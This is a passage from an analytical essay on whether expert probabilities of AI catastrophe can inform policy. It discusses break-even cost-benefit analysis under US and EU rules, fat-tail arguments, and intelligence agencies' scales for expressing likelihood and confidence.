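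Coarse ranges reduce this problem but do not remove it. Parker argues that values can influence how scientists build climate models, but that they affect a broad range less than a precise probability, because a modest change in the models' results often leaves the probability in the same range. Parker also describes the philosopher Heather Douglas's version of Rudner's reply, which applies to ranges too. It holds that any estimate of uncertainty is itself uncertain, so anyone who offers one implies that the remaining doubt is too small to matter, which is partly a judgement about the consequences of error.

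These arguments show that a published probability is not free of values, but a verbal description depends on them more. A panel that calls a risk "serious" has judged both how likely the harm is and how much risk is tolerable, and readers cannot separate the two. If it writes "1 to 5%", it leaves readers to decide most of what is tolerable. Stamenkovic (2024), in *Straightening the ‘value-laden turn’*, argues that scientists should minimise the influence of outside values when they accept or reject claims, even if they cannot exclude it. Numbers meet that standard fairly well, provided that panel members do not adjust them to get the policy they want. Blessenohl and Sarikaya call that kind of influence on policy procedurally unjust.

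### Acting on odds that citizens can reject

A government that is free to make the value judgement may still not be entitled to act on the figure. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a government that restricts people because of a forecast owes them an explanation, which it has to get from the forecaster, while someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them to anyone. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject".

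Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly. The people and companies who would lose access could fairly ask why, and "some experts thought the risk was 3%" would be a weak answer. Officials could justify a policy on asteroid risk much better, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to how governments use forecasts, but they do not ask forecasters to stop publishing them. They want each forecast to come with a clear account of its evidence and method, and they think policymakers should ignore surveys that merely report an average. A panel could meet the first demand by explaining its reasoning, but they would want policymakers to ignore a median that it copied from a survey without comment.

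One reply is that critics of probabilities rely on them too. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). That is a forecast about the same unprecedented event, but they don't say how likely the increase is or how large it would be. If they gave a number, others could examine it as closely as they examine other people's estimates.

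Governments also face dangers whose odds can't be justified the way the odds of an asteroid impact can. Countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, so the record is too limited to calculate the chance that a crisis will turn nuclear. Leaders still have to judge which steps would make that more likely. Asking advisers for probabilities can help even when their answers differ widely, because the advisers then have to say which events would change their estimates and by how much.

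A government that does not act is also relying on an estimate of the risk. If it would require AI developers to be licensed at a 20% risk of catastrophe but does not require it now, it is acting as if the risk were lower. Reasonable people can dispute both the 20% figure and the assumption that the risk is close to zero, and they would suffer the consequences if that assumption were wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that those who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of proof. This principle is appealing when people endanger only themselves, but when a company releases a dangerous model, much of the risk falls on people who had no say in the decision, many of them in other countries. Liberal states already restrict conduct that endangers others, such as drunk driving. But they have good statistics on drunk driving, so the comparison does not show how much evidence they would need to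 restrict AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say it matters less whether a forecast satisfies every reasonable person when the policy is low-stakes, such as preparing for economic disruption. This resembles Rudner's principle that how sure we need to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. But his principle covers mistakes in both directions, so a government that applied it would have to weigh the harm of a needless restriction against the harm of a catastrophe it could have prevented.

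## Cost-benefit analysis of AI rules and the probability it asks for

Regulators in the United States and the European Union already have procedures for weighing those two harms. Officials who propose a costly rule have to estimate its benefit. For a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe, the benefit is the size of the loss multiplied by how much the rule reduces its probability. Officials would probably first use a panel's figure in this calculation.

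### What US agencies have to estimate

US federal agencies must analyse the costs and benefits of any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year, according to the federal guide *Regulatory Impact Analysis*. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), in the president's office, reviews these analyses and sets out the method in Circular A-4. When it issued the 2003 version, OMB asked for a formal probability analysis of rules with an impact of more than $1 billion and told agencies that it might send a rule back if the analysis was inadequate. A licensing system for AI developers could easily cross both thresholds. The circular does not bind Congress or the states, so it would not apply to a law passed in California.

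OMB replaced the 2003 version of Circular A-4 in November 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and that OMB rescinded it in February 2025. An executive order had required OMB's director to reinstate the 2003 version, which has applied since.

Under the 2003 text, an agency that cannot estimate a probability may present several scenarios without quantifying how likely each is, and it should consider doing more research before it makes the rule. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, uses runaway AI as an example of a catastrophe whose odds are hard or impossible to quantify. He complains that OMB does not explain how to construct or use the scenarios. An agency could describe one future in which AI stays under control and another in which it doesn't, and still not know whether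 to adopt the rule. Waiting for more research raises the evidence dilemma, because it could leave society unprotected in the meantime.

Both versions of the circular also mention threshold analysis, usually called break-even analysis, in which the agency works out how large an unknown benefit would have to be to justify the rule. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) suggests using it to show decision-makers how much unquantified effects might matter.

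### What the EU asks of officials and developers

The European Commission prepares an impact assessment for proposals likely to have significant economic, social or environmental effects. Under its guidelines, officials should quantify these effects where feasible and proportionate, and otherwise describe them. Under the EU's precautionary principle, as the Commission explained it in 2000, authorities may act before scientists can determine a risk with enough certainty, provided the measures are proportionate, take account of costs and benefits, and remain open to revision. EU officials who lack a probability are therefore somewhat freer to act than American officials.

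The EU's rules for the most capable AI models did not go through this process. The Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act dates from 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states added the rules on general-purpose models during later negotiations.

Developers face a more direct demand for probabilities. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. In July 2025 the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the Act. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk from their most capable models, including loss of control and help with biological weapons. But they may express the estimate in words, either as a single rating such as "moderate" or as a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact".

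A company estimates the risk from its own model, while a panel would estimate the risk from all AI, so a company could not report the panel's figure as its own. Regulators could still use the panel's figure to check company estimates. If every developer reported a negligible risk and the panel reported 5%, regulators would have good reason to ask what explained the difference.

### The break-even probability

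Suppose a rule costs c a year, a catastrophe would cause a loss of L, and the rule removes a share r of the risk. If the catastrophe has a probability p of happening in any year without the rule, the rule prevents an expected loss of p × r × L a year. It is worth its cost when that is more than c, or in other words when

p > c / (r × L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. The analyst can calculate it without knowing p, and then only has to judge whether p is above or below it.

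To compare deaths with dollars, US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they derive mostly from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers would each give up $1,300 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The value rises with prices and incomes. *Breaking Bad* (Farber 2014) gave it as $9 million, and the Department of Transportation now uses $13.7 million for analyses in 2024 dollars. Other agencies use somewhat different values, so $13 million is a reasonable round number.

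At that value, a million deaths are a loss of $13 trillion. The table gives the yearly break-even probability for a rule that costs $10 billion a year.

| Loss | Rule removes 1% of the risk | Rule removes 10% | Rule removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion in damage | never breaks even | 100% | 20% |
| 1 million deaths | 7.7% | 0.8% | 0.15% |
| 100 million deaths | 0.08% | 0.008% | 0.0015% |

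If the rule cuts the risk of a million deaths by a tenth, it is worth having as long as the probability of those deaths is above about 0.8% a year. If it instead cuts the risk of $100 billion in damage by a tenth, it would break even only if that damage were certain to happen every year.

In the table, the loss occurs in the same year as the spending. The 2003 circular tells agencies to discount future effects at 3% and at 7% a year, which reduces the weight of a loss 20 years away to 55% or 26% of its undiscounted value. At the higher rate, the break-even probability for such a loss is almost four times the table's figure. This difference is large, but much smaller than the disagreement among experts about p.

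### "A million deaths or $100 billion"

Surveys sometimes put a million deaths and a $100 billion loss in one category. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about catastrophic outcomes that could qualify on either ground, and they acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. At official US values, a million deaths count for 130 times as much as $100 billion, which is what a single very destructive hurricane can cost.

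Suppose a panel announced a 2% chance each year of "a million deaths or $100 billion in damage", and a regulator was considering a $10 billion rule that would cut that chance by a tenth. If the whole 2% were the chance of a million deaths, the rule would prevent an expected loss of $26 billion a year, and the regulator should adopt it. If the whole 2% were the chance of $100 billion in damage, the rule would prevent an expected loss of $0.2 billion a year, and the regulator should reject it. The rule breaks even when deaths account for a little under two-fifths of the 2%. The regulator therefore cannot use the combined probability until someone divides it into separate probabilities for deaths and damage.

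Splitting it would not be quite enough, because the calculation needs the average loss across all the events that count, and "at least a million deaths" gives only the smallest. If half of those events killed a million people each and half killed 100 million each, the average would be about 50 million deaths, and the break-even probability would be about a fiftieth of what it is for exactly a million deaths.

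### Experience with counter-terrorism rules

US officials made heavy use of break-even analysis after the attacks of September 2001, because they had to justify security rules and nobody could give them reliable odds of another attack. In 2008, Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette of the RAND Corporation analysed one of these rules, which required people entering the country by land from Canada or Mexico to show a passport or similar document. They used a commercial model built for insurers, which estimated expected losses from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year. The rule would pay for itself if it prevented 7–13% of those losses. If the true risk was half the estimate, it would have to prevent 14–26%.

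Willis and LaTourrette used the same equation but solved it for r instead of p. Their result gave officials a clearer question, but it's still hard to know whether checking passports prevents a tenth of terrorism or almost none of it.

Sometimes the result of a cost-benefit analysis is so extreme that it can be judged without knowing the odds. John Mueller and Mark Stewart calculated in 2011 that the increase in US spending on homeland security since 2001 would be worth its cost only if it stopped more than four attacks a day like the attempted car bombing of Times Square, which few people would believe. An AI rule could be rejected just as quickly if, to be worth its cost, it had to halve the risk of an event with a 40% annual probability.

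The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran OMB's regulatory review office under President Obama, wants agencies to use break-even analysis in most cases where they can't quantify the benefits. Farber is doubtful, because agencies turn to the method when they are too uncertain to estimate a risk, and it may be optimistic to expect the same officials to say reliably whether the risk is above a threshold. He lists disasters that agencies failed to anticipate, including attacks with passenger jets and nuclear meltdowns after a tsunami. An official who has approved similar projects for years without an accident may come to treat a small risk as zero.

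Farber also warns about tail risk. The most probable level of harm may be well below the break-even point, with a small chance that the harm is far above it. An agency that asked only whether the harm was more likely than not to exceed the break-even point would get the wrong answer, and this mistake would be easy to make with AI. An official who thinks there is a 90% chance that AI poses no danger and a 10% chance that it has a 20% yearly probability of killing a million people should use an overall yearly probability of 2%, which is well above the break-even point of 0.8%.

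Farber also complains that a break-even test encourages people to see a decision as yes or no. When the Department of Justice proposed standards to prevent rape in prisons, the standards passed the test so easily that several commentators asked for stricter ones. The department refused, for reasons Farber considers dubious. An AI regulator should test each tightening of a rule separately. If a stricter version cost another $20 billion a year and removed only another 2% of the risk of a million deaths, the extra strictness would break even at a probability of 7.7%, even though the basic rule breaks even at 0.8%. A regulator choosing between the two would also need to know whether the probability is above 7.7%.

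### How much spending a small probability can justify

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, takes the calculation further in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) by comparing AI with Covid-19. In his account, the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. He also reasons from the value of a statistical life. If that value is $10 million, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

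Jones then builds a model in which society can spend money now to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. Over a wide range of assumptions, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even if people care only about themselves and not future generations. For the United States that is about $300 billion, or 30 times the cost of the rule in the table.

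The result depends on two inputs that Jones had to assume. He takes the probability of catastrophe from the range of expert opinion, and there is very little evidence on how much spending reduces the risk. If spending doesn't reduce it at all, the right amount to spend is zero, however high the probability. The comparison with Covid is also weaker than it looks, because a country may give up more or less in an emergency than it should, and some of the lost economic activity would have disappeared without any policy.

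Jones does establish that the conclusion doesn't depend on unusual ethical assumptions. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley reach the same conclusion about catastrophes in general, arguing that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies much more spending on prevention. They think an argument from the value of all future generations would go too far for a democratic government, because it would justify reducing the risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

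### Fat tails and Pascal's wager

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that, under some assumptions, even a small probability of catastrophe can justify spending any amount to prevent it. His "dismal theorem" was about climate change, but the mathematics applies to any catastrophe with a poorly understood upper limit.

Suppose a catastrophe reduces consumption to a fraction e^(−z) of its present level, so that a larger z means a worse catastrophe. People value an extra unit of consumption more when they are poorer. In a standard economic model its value rises to e^(ηz), where η measures aversion to risk. The expected value of setting aside one unit for the future is then the sum over all catastrophes of

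e^(ηz) × f(z)

where f(z) is the probability density of a catastrophe of size z. If f is a bell curve, it falls so quickly at large z that the sum is finite. But Weitzman showed that someone who has to learn the spread of the curve from limited data should end up with a fatter tail, in which f falls only as a power of z. With η equal to 2, moving from z = 10 to z = 20 multiplies the first term by about 485 million. If f falls as the fourth power of z, the same step divides it by only 16. The sum grows without limit, so society should apparently give up almost everything it has today to insure against the worst cases.

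William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society that believed the loss was unlimited would spend any amount to remove the tiniest chance of extinction by an asteroid, and no society behaves that way. Workers who accept dangerous jobs for a moderate rise in pay don't treat their own deaths as infinitely bad either. Weitzman accepted that limiting the loss would make the answer finite, but stressed that the answer would then depend heavily on the limit chosen.

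One obvious way to cap the loss is to set it at the death of everyone alive. At $13 million each, eight billion deaths are a loss of about $104 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times the world's yearly output. A rule that costs $10 billion a year and removes a tenth of the risk of extinction then breaks even if that risk is about one in a million a year. The cap makes the loss finite, but this threshold is so low that the cap only reduces the problem.

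In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare justifying policy by a small chance of an enormous loss to Pascal's wager, which holds that one should believe in God because even a minute chance of eternal punishment outweighs any cost of belief. They recognise that policymakers give little credence to infinite losses. But even a 1% risk to billions of lives would seem to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development, and they think it would be very unwise to take such measures based on estimates made without a method.

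The probabilities in dispute are not minute, which weakens the comparison with Pascal. The experienced forecasters in the 2022 tournament were the sceptical group, and their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is about 0.005% a year, or 50 times the break-even probability. That yearly probability is about half an average American's chance of dying in a road accident in a given year, a risk that governments regulate cars to reduce.

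Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the evidence is stronger, although it applies to r as much as to p. They expect restrictions to backfire. Suppose a regulator thinks a rule has a 60% chance of removing a tenth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding a tenth. The expected reduction is then 2% of the risk, and the break-even probability is five times what it would be if the rule were certain to remove a tenth. If the two chances are equal, the rule has no expected benefit, and no probability of catastrophe can justify it. For a catastrophe on this scale, whether the rule works matters more than whether the risk is 0.4% or 4%.

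An AI rule that passes a cost-benefit test may still prevent fewer expected deaths per dollar than spending the same money on pandemic preparation. Pascal's wager has a similar weakness, since many gods could make the same threat.

### Choosing without a single probability

Some writers would rather change the decision rule than look for a better probability estimate. As Farber recounts, Sunstein has proposed several versions of a precautionary principle for catastrophes. Under the mildest, regulators would take account of very unlikely disasters. Under a stronger version, they would pay for a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance. Under the strongest, they would identify the worst case and try to eliminate it. More recently, Sunstein has endorsed maximin, the worst-case rule that Jeffrey thought pessimistic, for some catastrophic risks and with safeguards on its use.

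Farber calls maximin a blunt tool, especially where precaution is expensive. It also does not clearly favor either option when both have a terrible worst case, and opponents of AI restrictions can describe one that restrictions could lead to, such as a less careful country taking the lead.

A compromise that Farber discusses takes a weighted average of the worst and the best expected results, with a weight α on the worst. For a simple yes-or-no rule this has a convenient consequence. If the experts' probabilities run from a low of p₁ to a high of p₂, the regulator should act as if the probability were

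α × p₂ + (1 − α) × p₁

Suppose estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from 0.01% to 5% a year, and the rule breaks even at 0.8%. A regulator who puts a weight, α, of more than about 16% on the worst case should adopt the rule. The scientists supply the range and the government chooses α. But the result depends mostly on the top of the range, so a panel would have to be careful about whose estimate it accepted as the highest.

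*Dark Speculation* (2025) objects, more radically, that nobody can fully list the events that frontier AI might cause, let alone give them probabilities. It proposes repeated rounds in which people first construct detailed scenarios of possible disasters and analysts then assign losses and probabilities to them. If the objection is right, a break-even analysis of two or three named catastrophes will understate the benefits of a broad rule, such as a requirement that developers be able to shut their systems down, because the rule also protects against catastrophes the analysis doesn't name. It will not understate the benefits of a narrow rule, such as one that makes companies screen orders for synthetic DNA.

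### A global figure and a national rule

Suppose a panel published a clear figure, such as a 1% chance each year that AI kills a million people somewhere in the world. A US regulator considering a rule that would cost $10 billion might compare that figure with the break-even probability of 0.8% and conclude that the rule narrowly passes.

That would be a mistake under the present circular, because agencies should focus on costs and benefits to US citizens and residents under the 2003 text and report effects abroad separately. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if the deaths were spread evenly, about 40,000 would be American, a loss of roughly $520 billion. The rule would then break even at a risk of about 19% a year, far above 1%.

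In its more flexible 2023 revision, OMB allowed agencies to count effects on foreigners in their main analysis when, for example, this would support international cooperation by encouraging other countries to do the same. This matters a good deal for AI because, if every country counted only its own deaths, each could reject a rule that would leave them all better off if they adopted it together.

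The share of the risk that a rule removes also depends on which country adopts it. A rule might remove a tenth of the world's risk if the country hosts several of the leading developers, but almost nothing if it hosts none. In either case, some AI development could move abroad.

A global probability could therefore supply only one of the estimates missing from a national regulator's analysis. The regulator would still have to estimate the rule's effect and the national share of the loss, which might be no easier than estimating the probability. The figure would suit governments negotiating a common rule better, because together they bear the whole loss and control much more of the risk.

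## Numerical probability standards in intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts also have to tell governments how likely unprecedented events are, and they have argued for more than 70 years about whether to use numbers. In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility" that year. A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official because his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

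In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalled that the disagreement on the board shook him perhaps more than the misunderstanding with the reader. The board had approved 28 earlier estimates, and he wondered how often its members had only seemed to agree. The 40 members of the UN's AI panel could have the same problem with a phrase like "grows significantly". They could find out by privately writing down their odds before approving the wording, even if they never published a number.

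### Kent's chart

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, drew up a chart that tied words to odds. They began with 11 grades, decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions, and settled on five. "Almost certain" meant 93% (give or take about 6 points), "probable" meant about 75%, and "almost certainly not" meant 7% (give or take about 5 points).

They kept the word "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned adjectives such as "serious" in front of it. If nobody can estimate the probability of severe loss of control, then by that rule the UN panel was right to say openly in September that it was not estimating it. But Kent thought hard estimates were rarely impossible, and he suspected his colleagues of using vague words to avoid responsibility for the ones that were only difficult.

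When Kent's analysts refused to give a figure, officials would reply that they needed it for planning and would otherwise get it from people who knew far less. His office usually gave in but labelled the results "assumptions for planning". It once printed a warning in red across its tables in case someone separated them from the text.

Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought his chart gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up trying to make it official. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes how vague wording may have done harm in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a force of Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in a report that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy took the phrase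 as encouragement and authorised the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed.

### The American, British and IPCC scales

The National Intelligence University traces the present American rules partly to the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which was badly wrong and used statements of confidence without explaining them. In 2004 Congress required reviews of whether intelligence reports expressed uncertainty properly, and a 2007 directive put this into effect. In 2015 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, replaced that directive with *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203), which ties seven sets of terms to percentages.

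British analysts use a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick, which appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The table shows both scales beside the main terms the IPCC uses.

| US Directive 203 | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Remote, almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
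| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

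An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst and a "realistic possibility" to a British one. The IPCC's ranges overlap, and it also allows a few intermediate terms, such as "extremely unlikely" for 0–5%. The British ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst whose estimate is 7% has to move it up or down. An AI panel with members from many countries would have to choose one scale and print it beside its findings.

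Even when a standard gives probability words numerical ranges, readers may go by what the words ordinarily mean to them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that people understood scales based on evidence about ordinary usage better than the scales that the IPCC and the American and British agencies then used. People understand words with no agreed range less well. In a survey published by the CIA, analysts and policy staff most often took "could", "might" and "possibly" to mean 50%, but only between half and two-thirds of them answered within ten percentage points of that.

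### Likelihood and confidence

The American and British standards both separate likelihood from confidence, which describes how good the basis for a judgement is. Most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who knows nothing about the two candidates in an election might also give each a 50% chance of winning, but with low confidence.

British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state what remains uncertain and, where they can, what would raise the rating. Under the American directive, analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the two.

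Intelligence agencies have not always kept probability and confidence separate. Friedman and colleagues point to the 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election, which included a guide to likelihood terms but used none of them in its key judgements. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had "moderate confidence". Readers could not tell whether the NSA thought the claim was less probable or only less well supported. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) notes that analysts and decision-makers often struggle even to define confidence.

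An AI panel would need the distinction between probability and confidence more than most intelligence agencies do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists put the yearly risk of an AI disaster at 2% with low confidence, and the risk of an equally deadly pandemic at 2% with high confidence. A government deciding today whether to pay for protection would use 2% for both. But the AI estimate could easily change to 0.2% or 10% next year, so the government would have more reason to fund research on the AI risk than on the pandemic risk, and to prefer AI rules it could later reverse.

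### How accurate analysts are

A scale clarifies what analysts mean but doesn't make their forecasts accurate. The most encouraging evidence of accuracy comes from *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which studied 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave numerical probabilities in internal drafts, but the finished reports omitted them. Experts from outside the analysts' division later judged whether each event had happened.

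In 94% of cases, the analysts gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. Their stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points on average, mostly because the analysts were too cautious. They were most cautious about hard questions and those that mattered most to policymakers.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, worried about "apple-orange comparisons" between these Canadian analysts and the political experts in earlier research, who had done much worse. The abstract of *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a larger study by the researchers who assessed the Canadians, again reports very good calibration and no support for the idea that easy topics explained it.

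*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found that national security officials were overconfident. Friedman asked 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners how likely various statements about world affairs were to be true, and collected over 60,000 answers. Statements to which they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time. More than two-thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. When some of them used words instead, the statements they called a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time, more than twice the 5% limit in US Intelligence Community Directive 203, although they used an older scale that didn't define its terms exactly.

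Procedure probably explains much of the difference. Friedman's officials answered quick surveys on their own, while the Canadian analysts consulted other experts and had to defend each forecast to a manager. A panel that deliberates for months would be closer to the Canadians in this respect. But careful procedure doesn't guarantee good calibration. Friedman describes a study in which 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation from formal US intelligence estimates were quite overconfident at first and improved over time.

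Two other findings from his survey could help a panel. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence made noticeably better estimates. Friedman also asked half the officials for the probability that a statement was true and the other half for the probability that its opposite was true, such as that one group had killed more civilians than another, or fewer. The average answers to the two versions added up to 110% instead of 100%. A panel that asked its members only for the chance that people will lose control of AI might therefore get a higher answer than if it also asked for the chance that they will keep it.

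The Canadian record has a serious limitation as evidence about forecasting catastrophes, because the analysts' scale had no value between zero and one in ten. Mandel and Barnes also found that making the forecasts more extreme corrected most of their excess caution, but this correction turned every 10% into zero. It improved the average accuracy of forecasts about Middle Eastern politics, but it would also change a panel's 10% estimate of an AI catastrophe to zero.

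### What rounding costs

If analysts can distinguish 60% from 70%, a scale that labels both "likely" loses information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured this loss using 888,328 forecasts from a 2011–2015 tournament in which volunteers gave percentage probabilities for events such as a North Korean nuclear test. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its band on such a scale, then rescored it with the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome.

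| Scale | Average error, all forecasters | Average error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven bands of Directive 203 | 0.7% higher | 6.1% higher |
| Three equal bands | 12% higher | 236% higher |
| Two equal bands | 31% higher | 562% higher |

The "superforecasters" were the top 2% of performers each year. For everyone else, rounding forecasts to the seven American bands reduced accuracy very little. The difference between the groups was even larger for probabilities near zero. When the researchers used an older American scale whose lowest band ran from 0 to 14%, rounding within that band raised the superforecasters' error by 86% on average. Across all forecasters, the average error rose by 3%, while the median error fell slightly.

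A panel would therefore want to know whether its members were more like the superforecasters or the other forecasters. It couldn't judge this from their qualifications, because education and numeracy barely predicted who could make fine distinctions. Practice, teamwork and an hour of training in probability mattered more, and a panel could provide all three.

The Brier score also understates how much rounding would matter to a government worried about tail risk. If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster states q, the expected score worsens by (q − p)². Rounding 60% up to 67.5%, the middle of "likely", worsens it by 0.0056. Rounding 1% up to 3%, the middle of "remote", worsens it by 0.0004, about a fourteenth as much. But the second change triples the expected loss from a catastrophe, while the first raises it by an eighth. The tournament's forecasts were also made an average of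 76 days before the questions were settled, so they cannot show how finely anyone can judge the risks of the 2030s.

### Why analysts resist numbers

Both standards attach numbers to words, but analysts still mostly use the words in their reports. The UK government explains that a figure such as 55% could make a judgement look more precise than it is, since most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data. American agencies have had the same worry. According to an article published by the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976. By 2015 it was telling analysts it did not condone the practice.

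In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested whether precise-looking numbers make officials reckless. They gave national security officials fictional proposals, such as a raid to rescue hostages, and expressed the chances of success either in words or as percentages. The numbers did not increase support for acting. In one group of 199 officials, average support for the raid was 4.5 on a seven-point scale with numbers and 5.3 with words, and those who saw numbers were also more inclined to wait for more information. In another group of 208, support was about the same with numbers as with words across all the proposals.

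The extra caution seen in the experiment is a good answer to the fear that numbers create false certainty, but it is hard to say what that caution would mean for AI. The experiment involved military action, where doing nothing was the obvious cautious choice. With AI, a cautious official might hesitate to let a company release a powerful model, or might hesitate to regulate the company.

A second experiment gave the sceptics more support. Officials who estimated probabilities as percentages had errors 14% larger than those who chose among seven phrases, because they gave more answers close to 0 or 100%. The gap was smaller when the phrases were translated into numbers in other ways, and it was not significant among the more accurate half of the officials. The researchers suspect that professional analysts would have less of this problem and that training could correct it. Friedman's larger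 study found severe overconfidence with both words and numbers.

Analysts may also dislike numbers because numbers make mistakes easier to prove. An analyst who writes that an event "might" happen can defend the forecast whether or not it does. The Canadian analysts did not put a number on about 16% of their unconditional forecasts because they had used words like this. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, reports that analysts usually object strongly when its researchers propose to measure the accuracy of forecasts, although the US forecasts it studied were reasonably calibrated. Scientists on an AI panel also have reputations to protect, so their reluctance to give odds is not always evidence that the odds are unknowable.

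### Whether the standards suit an AI panel

An AI panel could adopt a published scale now and would at least learn whether its members agreed. But the existing scales are least useful for the low probabilities that the panel would most need to distinguish. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion a year and removes 4% of the yearly risk of a disaster that kills a million people. If preventing a death is valued at $13 million, the rule breaks even when the risk is about 1.9% a year. An American analyst would call both a 1% risk and a 5% risk "remote", yet the rule is worth its cost only at 5%. Over ten years, a 1% yearly risk adds up to about a 10% chance of disaster, and a 5% yearly risk to about 40%.

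The British band is wider still, because it has no lower limit. According to a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a risk generally belongs in the national security risk assessment, which officials use to plan for emergencies, if evidence suggests at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of it in the next year, or if potential attackers have the intent and the capability. On the yardstick, a 1-in-100,000 risk and one 5,000 times as large are both a "remote chance". A panel would need finer bands for rare events, or would have to publish numerical probabilities.

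Intelligence analysts can rely on their readers more than a panel can. Most of their reports go to a small number of officials, many of whom have seen the scale before and can telephone the author. Kent discovered his problem because a reader asked him a question. The UN panel writes for every member state, often through translators, and for journalists who will quote single sentences to a public that may react differently. Some intelligence assessments do reach the public, however. Britain's Defence Intelligence has used the yardstick's terms in public updates on the war in Ukraine and published a chart to explain them. Access to the author does not always prevent misunderstanding either, since Kennedy could have asked what "a fair chance" meant. If anything, a panel's distance from its readers is a reason to put the percentages in the sentence itself, because a minister who reads "remote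 (1–5%)" does not need to find the annex.

Agencies can also check their probability scales against outcomes. The Canadian division produced more than 1,500 forecasts with clear outcomes in about six years. A panel that published five probabilities of catastrophe a year would need about 300 years to publish as many, and most would concern the same few events.

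## Whether the odds can be checked

Intelligence agencies can count how often their forecasts come true. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can check a probability of human extinction from AI this way. They reject three ways of justifying such a figure to a sceptic: comparing the event with past cases, deducing the figure from a theory, and pointing to the forecaster's record on other questions.

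### Past cases and theories

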